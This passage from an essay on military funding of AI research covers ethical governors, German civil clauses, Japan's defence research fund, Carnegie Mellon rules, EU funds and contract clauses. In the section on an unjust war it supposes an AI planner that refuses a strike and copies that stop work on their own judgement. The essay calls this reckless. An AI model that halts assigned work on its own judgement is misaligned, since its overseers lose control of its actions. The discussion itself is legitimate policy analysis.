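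A weapons sponsor can't be blamed for limits on the machine's conclusions if the civilian version has the same limits. Kuipers's public testimony does depend on the source of the money, because people notice who pays. His warning about renewals also depends on it, but only over time. Two projects that are identical today may differ after three renewals, when one agency has asked for better science and the other for a demonstration at an air base. Rohde (2026), in *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?*, expects this kind of drift at the University of Michigan, where she thinks a computing facility shared with the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory will draw researchers towards the laboratory's questions.

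If this is right, the strongest objection to the money itself is about what the sponsor will ask for next.

### A sponsor who rewrites the principles

Suppose a team agrees to build a governor that blocks any strike likely to kill more than two civilians and requires a commander to give written reasons for an exception. Halfway through, a new government raises the limit to ten and drops the requirement for written reasons. The team only has to change a number and delete a rule, and everything else works as well as before.

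This is a problem for Arkin's claim that constrained weapons do less harm, which assumes that the constraints will last. A mechanism that reliably enforces good rules will enforce bad ones just as reliably, whereas a soldier who disliked the new rules might hesitate. Arkin's argument still holds if the new rules are better than none, but he also has to account for the possibility that the weapon will keep its reputation for being ethical after the rules that justified it are gone.

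The case against compatibility is stronger because a sponsor that allows a machine to refuse certain missions can later withdraw that permission. A solicitation is therefore poor evidence of what the finished system will be allowed to decide. But the power to rewrite a machine's principles isn't always bad. For instance, an elected government should be able to correct a rule that protects fighters who shoot from a cemetery.

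After the change, the researchers have to decide again, because they had agreed to help enforce a different set of principles. The slippery slope Kuipers describes normally takes years, but here it happens in one afternoon, which at least makes it easy to notice. Parnas is the most useful example, because he left once he concluded that the project couldn't do what its supporters promised, and he told the public why.

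### A machine that concludes the war is unjust

The last case is a language model that plans supplies and air strikes for an invasion. It has processed the government's speeches, the intelligence reports and much international law. Before planning the first strike, it reports that the war is one of aggression and nobody should fight it.

Arkin's argument holds up only because it is limited to conduct within a war. It leaves aside whether the war is just, so his robot would fight lawfully even on the wrong side. This separation has a respectable tradition behind it. The philosopher Michael Walzer holds that soldiers are not to blame for the injustice of their country's war if they fight by the rules. The philosopher Jeff McMahan replies that people who fight for an unjust cause have no right to kill those who are defending themselves. If McMahan is right, every shot a machine fires for an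 unjust cause may be wrong, even if the machine obeys all the rules of engagement.

The conclusion that a particular war is wrong is also the one a weapons sponsor is most likely to rule out. The sponsor could argue that it treats people the same way, since American law excuses conscientious objectors who oppose all war but not those who object only to a particular one. But leaders need thousands of people to carry out a war, and if enough of them think it is wrong, some will leak documents, desert or refuse to fight. Machines that can't conclude that a war is wrong, or can't tell anyone, would remove this informal protection.

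Restoring it by letting the machine act on its own judgement would be reckless, because that judgement could be as mistaken, or as easy to manipulate, as that of the planner that refused to hit the power station. If every copy of the same model stopped work at once, a country defending itself against a real invasion could lose in a day. This danger would exist even if a charity had paid for the model, so the incompatibility is partly between safety and moral independence, and changing the sponsor won't remove it.

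The planner in this example only reported its conclusion and left people to decide. A military sponsor could ask for this behavior and test for it in simulated wars, some just and some unjust. ASIMOV's solicitation already raised the ethics of going to war, so the subject isn't forbidden. The sponsor would also have to decide who receives the report, because the officials who started the war could delete it if it went only to them.

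## Refusing, negotiating or replacing military money

Kuipers turned down military grants for himself and his laboratory, but a university or a national academy can decide for thousands of researchers, including many who disagree. Some institutions have refused military money altogether, while others accept it only if researchers can publish. Governments, philanthropists and companies also pay for AI safety work, so researchers can apply to them instead.

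### German civil clauses

Some German universities have committed themselves to civilian research, usually through a *Zivilklausel*, or civil clause. The University of Bremen adopted the first in 1986, and about 70 institutions have followed. Some clauses reject any research with a military purpose. Others only commit the university to peaceful aims, which a researcher working on air defence could claim to share.

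A rule against research for military purposes is hard to apply to AI. Software that recognises objects in fog could help an ambulance or a missile, and the researchers may not know how it will be used when they apply for money. A ban on military sponsors would be easier to enforce, but it would stop a defence ministry from paying for research into better burn treatments. It would also let a car company pay for the fog software and later sell it to an army.

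State governments disagree about civil clauses. Bremen requires its public universities to have them, while North Rhine-Westphalia dropped a similar requirement in 2019. Bavaria has gone furthest against them with a law to support the German armed forces, which took effect in August 2024 and forbids universities to limit research to civilian uses. The law also allows the state government to require a university to cooperate with the armed forces if the government finds this necessary for national security.

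No Bavarian university seems to have had a civil clause at the time, so the law only prevented future ones. Opponents, including the education union GEW, challenged it in Bavaria's constitutional court in 2025. Both sides appeal to academic freedom. A civil clause can stop a professor from accepting a grant she wants, while the Bavarian law stops a university from adopting a policy that most of its staff may support. A professor in Bavaria can still choose not to apply for military funding, but without her university's backing.

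### Japan's research fund

Japan provides better evidence of what refusal achieves, because its defence ministry publishes its research fund's terms and applicant numbers. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, resolved in 1950 and again in 1967 never to do research for war or military purposes. It acted out of remorse for scientists' part in earlier wars.

In 2015 the procurement agency of Japan's defence ministry (防衛装備庁, or ATLA in English) opened a fund for basic research that might one day be useful for defence. Under the first contract, researchers needed the agency's written consent before they published, though it couldn't refuse without good reason. A comparison by the Science Council of Japan's staff, *安全保障技術研究推進制度 委託契約事務処理要領（契約書の様式等含む）の改訂点について* (2017), shows that by February 2017 researchers only had to notify the agency. The new contract also ruled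 out giving them secret information or classifying their results.

The ministry made these concessions before the council took its formal position. A council committee had questioned ATLA's officials in November 2016. A month later, ATLA promised the new terms in a one-page notice (防衛装備庁, *安全保障技術研究推進制度の運営について*, 2016) and attributed them to that questioning. Scientists therefore won better terms by arguing with the sponsor while it still hoped they would apply.

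The Science Council of Japan still objected. Its *Statement on Research for Military Security*, adopted in March 2017, reaffirmed the two earlier resolutions and criticised the fund for seeking results useful for defence equipment and for having ATLA's own officials, not outside experts, supervise the projects. The council did not forbid anyone to apply, but it asked each university to review proposals that might serve military purposes, and called for more money for civilian research. According to Study International, Hiroshima University and Kansai University went further and announced that they would not approve their researchers' applications.

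A briefing for applicants, 防衛装備庁's *令和８年度 安全保障技術研究推進制度 公募要領 説明資料* (2026), gives the fund's budget and applications for each year. These are some of the figures:

| Year | Budget | Applications from universities | Applications from public institutes and companies | University projects chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | ¥0.3 billion | 58 | 51 | 4 |
| 2016 | ¥0.6 billion | 23 | 21 | 5 |
| 2017 | ¥11 billion | 22 | 82 | 0 |
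| 2020 | ¥9.5 billion | 9 | 111 | 2 |
| 2023 | ¥11.2 billion | 23 | 96 | 5 |
| 2025 | ¥11.4 billion | 123 | 217 | 20 |

University applications fell from 58 to 9, but most of that fall came in 2016, before the statement. Other applicants also lost interest that year. Applicants may have been discouraged because only 9 of the first 109 had won anything.

In 2017 the budget grew about eighteen-fold and applications from institutes and companies almost quadrupled, but universities sent one fewer than the year before. The council's public opposition is the most likely reason university applications didn't rise too. The ministry still funded research, and from 2018 the fund chose at least 20 projects a year, most of them from institutes and companies.

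Opposition then weakened. *Security and Research at University* (Nishiyama, 2021) reports that when a group of researchers asked Utsunomiya University to withdraw from a project in December 2021, the university replied that there was no need. Universities sent 291 applications in 2026, according to Вести.ru's *Университеты Японии отбросили табу на военские исследования*, which cites the South China Morning Post. Including other applicants, the total was a record 560 applications, of which the ministry chose 47, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Đại học Nhật Bản đổ xô xin tài trợ quốc phòng*, which cites The Japan Times.

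The Вести.ru article links the increase to the more measured line that the Science Council has taken since 2022 on technology with both civilian and military uses. This fits the timing, as university applications roughly doubled in each of the next two years. But they nearly tripled in 2025, when the agency began to offer grants as well as contracts. Universities keep equipment they buy with a grant, while equipment bought under a contract belongs to the agency when the project ends and normally has to be returned. Some professors may therefore have applied because they needed equipment, and others because they had changed their minds about defence.

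Nishiyama, who favours defence research, also thinks the academic objection was inconsistent. He cites a 2020 report by the Kyodo news agency that 45 Japanese universities had exchange agreements with seven Chinese universities that help develop equipment for China's armed forces. Nine of the 45 had done joint research with the Chinese universities. He doesn't show that these were the universities that refused the ministry's money, but a university that worries about military uses has to consider its partners as well as its sponsors.

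### What the Japanese terms allow now

The fund's draft budget for 2026 was ¥12.9 billion, roughly $80 million, and one project can receive up to ¥2 billion over five years. On paper, its researchers have more freedom than DICE's. The agency lists 23 themes, including AI and controlling several drones at once, but applicants propose their own projects within a theme. Outside academics choose the winners on scientific grounds and don't consider whether the results could be used in defence equipment.

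Researchers now have to notify the agency before publishing only if they expect the publication to have a large effect on society. The agency's staff still monitor every project, which was one of the council's main objections, but they cannot change a research plan against the researcher's wishes. Projects longer than three years normally have a review halfway through, in which the outside academics can recommend more money, less money or cancellation.

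The grants still have a military purpose. In the full rules, 防衛装備庁's *令和８年度 安全保障技術研究推進制度（補助事業） 公募要領* (2026), the agency says it wants to find promising technologies early and secure a lasting technological advantage, and does not want research whose only aim is to discover the truth. It plans to turn useful results into equipment itself, in separate projects that grant recipients do not have to join. Scientists who objected to helping the military therefore have the same reason to refuse as in 2015, even though there is little secrecy left to object to.

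The Japanese government now wants more permanent arrangements. The ministry plans to pay for defence research centres at universities and national institutes, with results open to publication in principle, according to 오's *日, 대학·국립연구기관에 방위전문연구소 신설...AI·우주 기초연구 강화*, which cites the newspaper Nikkei. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Work with Industries, Academia on Dual-Use Tech* describes a government strategy adopted in July 2026 to build research bases outside universities, with protection against leaks. Nishiyama had recommended that Japan consider a version of the American system, in which a university keeps confidential research in a separate institute.

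### Carnegie Mellon's rule

Carnegie Mellon depends heavily on Pentagon money, and for decades its main rule has restricted secrecy, whatever the research is for. Under Carnegie Mellon University's *Restricted Research* (1988), ordinary departments may not do classified research or accept any project that requires them to delay publication by more than six months. This rules out a secret study of hospital software but allows a theorem about missile guidance if its author can publish it.

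The policy makes an exception for "semi-autonomous units" outside the academic departments, and names the Mellon Institute and the Pentagon-funded Software Engineering Institute. Professors can do restricted research with these units only as consultants or on formal leave from their departments. They can't use the work to win promotion until they are free to publish it. The university reviews all its restricted contracts every year and reports on them to staff and students.

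At Carnegie Mellon University, students have the most protection from publication delays. A sponsor can take 30 days to check a student's paper for proprietary information it supplied, but otherwise can't delay work that counts towards a degree. The university is stricter in negotiations, telling sponsors in its *Publication Policy* that professors normally accept a delay of 30 days and never more than 90, and that theses can't be delayed at all.

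The publication rule keeps secrecy out of classrooms but doesn't reduce military research. According to The Nation, American universities set up or expanded many of their separate centres after the Vietnam War to keep classified work away from ordinary campus life. More recently, the armed services have moved back onto campus. Army officers have trained at Carnegie Mellon and developed algorithms with its staff and students, and the Air Force has put $15 million into a similar arrangement on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's main campus. The Nation complains that no university has seriously debated this. The rule gives nobody a reason to start that debate, since much of the military work can comply with it.

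The rule is useful to a safety researcher mainly in bargaining. The Pentagon's standard disclosure clause sets no deadline for approving a paper, so a Carnegie Mellon department should insist on an exemption or turn the award down. A professor who asks for the exemption doesn't have to seem difficult, because she can attribute the request to the university.

### Conditions in European law

The European Defence Fund shows that a sponsor can also restrict itself. The European Union budgeted about €8 billion for the fund from 2021 to 2027, roughly a third of it for research. Applicants must assess the ethical problems in their proposals. The European Commission then screens the proposals, sends difficult ones to independent experts in defence ethics, and can demand changes to a proposal or reject it.

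The fund's founding regulation bars funding for weapons that international law prohibits. It also bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over decisions to select and attack human targets. Defensive work such as early warning systems and countermeasures can still be funded.

The exclusion is narrow. It covers only strikes against humans, so a weapon that finds and attacks radars by itself might qualify for funding even though radars have crews. It also requires only that human control be possible, so a commander need not use it. Each country can still develop excluded weapons with its own money.

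The exclusion in the European regulation is harder to remove than the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, because changing the regulation takes a vote of the European Parliament and the agreement of member governments. The exclusion also binds the sponsor before any researcher applies, so a small laboratory gets the same protection as a large company with good lawyers.

Projects under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme until 2027, must focus exclusively on civilian applications. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a €175 billion successor for 2028 to 2034 that could also support research with both civilian and military uses. Supporters point out that these uses are hard to separate in fields such as AI, and that Europe pays twice when civilian and military teams solve the same problem. Critics fear that military priorities will take money from civilian research and that security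 rules will spread to open projects. If the change goes through, researchers who want to avoid defence work will have to check each call for proposals, because the programme will no longer be exclusively civilian.

### Civilian money for safety research

Britain has copied part of DARPA's method without its military mission. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) opened in 2023 with £800 million for its first years. Its programme directors serve limited terms and have much the same powers as DARPA's programme managers.

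One of its programmes, Safeguarded AI, began with a budget of £59 million. Researchers build a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and specify precisely what must never happen in it. An AI system then proposes a way to run the grid and a proof that it stays within those limits. A much simpler program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. However, the guarantee is only as reliable as the model of the grid, and it doesn't cover dangers that nobody thought to include.

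The Alignment Project is closer to an ordinary research fund. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, opened it in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping such models under control. The fund had grown to about £27 million by February 2026, when it announced its first 60 or so grants. Five MURI teams will receive roughly the same amount, but the money goes further in alignment research because most alignment researchers don't need equipment as expensive as test aircraft.

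Philanthropists have supported the field for longer. The largest of these funders, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), offered about $40 million in a single call for technical safety research in 2025. AI companies employ many safety researchers themselves and also give money to outsiders. Here is how these sponsors compare with DARPA:

| Sponsor | Who sets the question | Who may publish | Who can stop the work | What conflict of interest remains |
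|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, in DICE | A programme manager | The teams, though some need permission | DARPA, partly on the results of contests | The sponsor wants the technology for war |
| Japan's defence fund | The ministry picks themes and researchers propose projects | The researchers | The ministry, advised by outside academics | The same ministry develops weapons |
| European Defence Fund | The Commission and member governments | The participants, within security rules | The Commission | Governments and companies hope to buy or sell the results |
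| ARIA | A programme director | The researchers, under their agreements | ARIA | The director judges an approach that he or she chose |
| Alignment Project | The institute sets priorities and researchers propose projects | The researchers, under their agreements | The institute | AI companies help to pay for the fund |
| Philanthropy | The foundation, often after asking researchers | Usually the researchers | The foundation, mainly by not renewing | Donors may have a stake in AI companies |
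| AI company | The company | Outside researchers usually, its own staff with approval | The company | It sells the product that the researchers study |

Every sponsor in the table can stop paying, and most choose the research question, so changing sponsors exposes a researcher to different pressures. For the team that wants to study whether anyone should build 100,000 military agents, the Alignment Project or a foundation would be a much better choice than DARPA, because neither needs the agents. A team studying whether a company should release its next model would have good reason to avoid that company's money.

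The line between civilian and military money is also less clear than it looks in the table. OpenAI and Anthropic have both contributed to the Alignment Project and supplied the Pentagon. The AI Security Institute works with the British defence ministry on security risks, and ministers can give ARIA directions on national security grounds. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for much of Coefficient Giving's work, was an early investor in Anthropic. A researcher who wants no link at all to military AI would find few sponsors, though these connections don't show that anyone has influenced a grant.

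Civilian money also can't replace military data. A team that needs them has to negotiate for access even if a charity pays its salaries.

### Clauses to ask for

A researcher who decides to accept a defence award can try to change its terms. The best time is after the agency has chosen the team but before anyone signs, when the university can still say no.

Researchers can start by asking for a written decision that the work is fundamental research. The Pentagon's standard disclosure clause already allows its contracting officers to make this decision. The Japanese fund goes further and promises everyone it pays that they can publish openly. The rest of the agreement must be consistent with the decision. University of California guidance allows a brief review to protect patents or the sponsor's confidential data, but not one that lets the sponsor withhold the results.

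A time limit on publication review also has precedents, mostly in university rules. The University of Oregon's *Proprietary Research* caps the total delay at 90 days, as does Carnegie Mellon. Both rules mainly concern sponsors worried about patents and commercial information, and a defence agency may reply that security reviews take longer. The Japanese contract is a stronger precedent because a defence ministry agreed to give up its power of consent altogether. A team should ask for a sentence allowing it to publish if the sponsor hasn't objected in writing within, say, 30 days, because otherwise an official can exceed the time limit by not answering.

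The right to report negative results usually comes with the right to publish, so the Japanese terms are a precedent for both. The Japanese agency rejects projects whose applicants plan to keep the results to themselves. Stating the right separately in an American award is worthwhile, as is tying payments to running the tests rather than passing them.

Defence research awards need a separate clause for safety flaws, because a model's developer sometimes needs a warning before a paper is published. There seems to be no clear precedent for such a clause. The closest American law protects employees of Pentagon contractors and grant recipients from reprisals if they report a substantial danger to public health or safety. It covers reports to Congress, inspectors general and certain other officials, but not to the company whose model has the flaw. A workable clause would let the team warn the developer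 within a few days, after removing any details of the military mission, and tell the sponsor at the same time. The sponsor could still object, but would have to do so quickly, in writing and with reasons.

There are only partial precedents for letting researchers leave a project when its purpose changes. Under general US grant rules, a university can end a grant by giving written notice and its reasons, which could include a new military use. DARPA's model prototype agreement lets a team leave only if the work looks fruitless. An ordinary procurement contract normally lets the government end the work at its convenience but gives the contractor no such right. Under the Japanese contracts, both sides must agree to any change in the content of the research. The ministry therefore couldn't turn a study of rescue robots into a study of armed ones on its own, but it could still use the published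 results for both.

Even if a team uses an exit clause, the sponsor usually keeps its rights to whatever the team has already delivered. The agreement should state what the research is for, so that it is harder to dispute later whether the purpose has changed. It should also cover a few months of salaries after the team leaves, because a professor is unlikely to use an exit clause if her students would lose their pay the next day.
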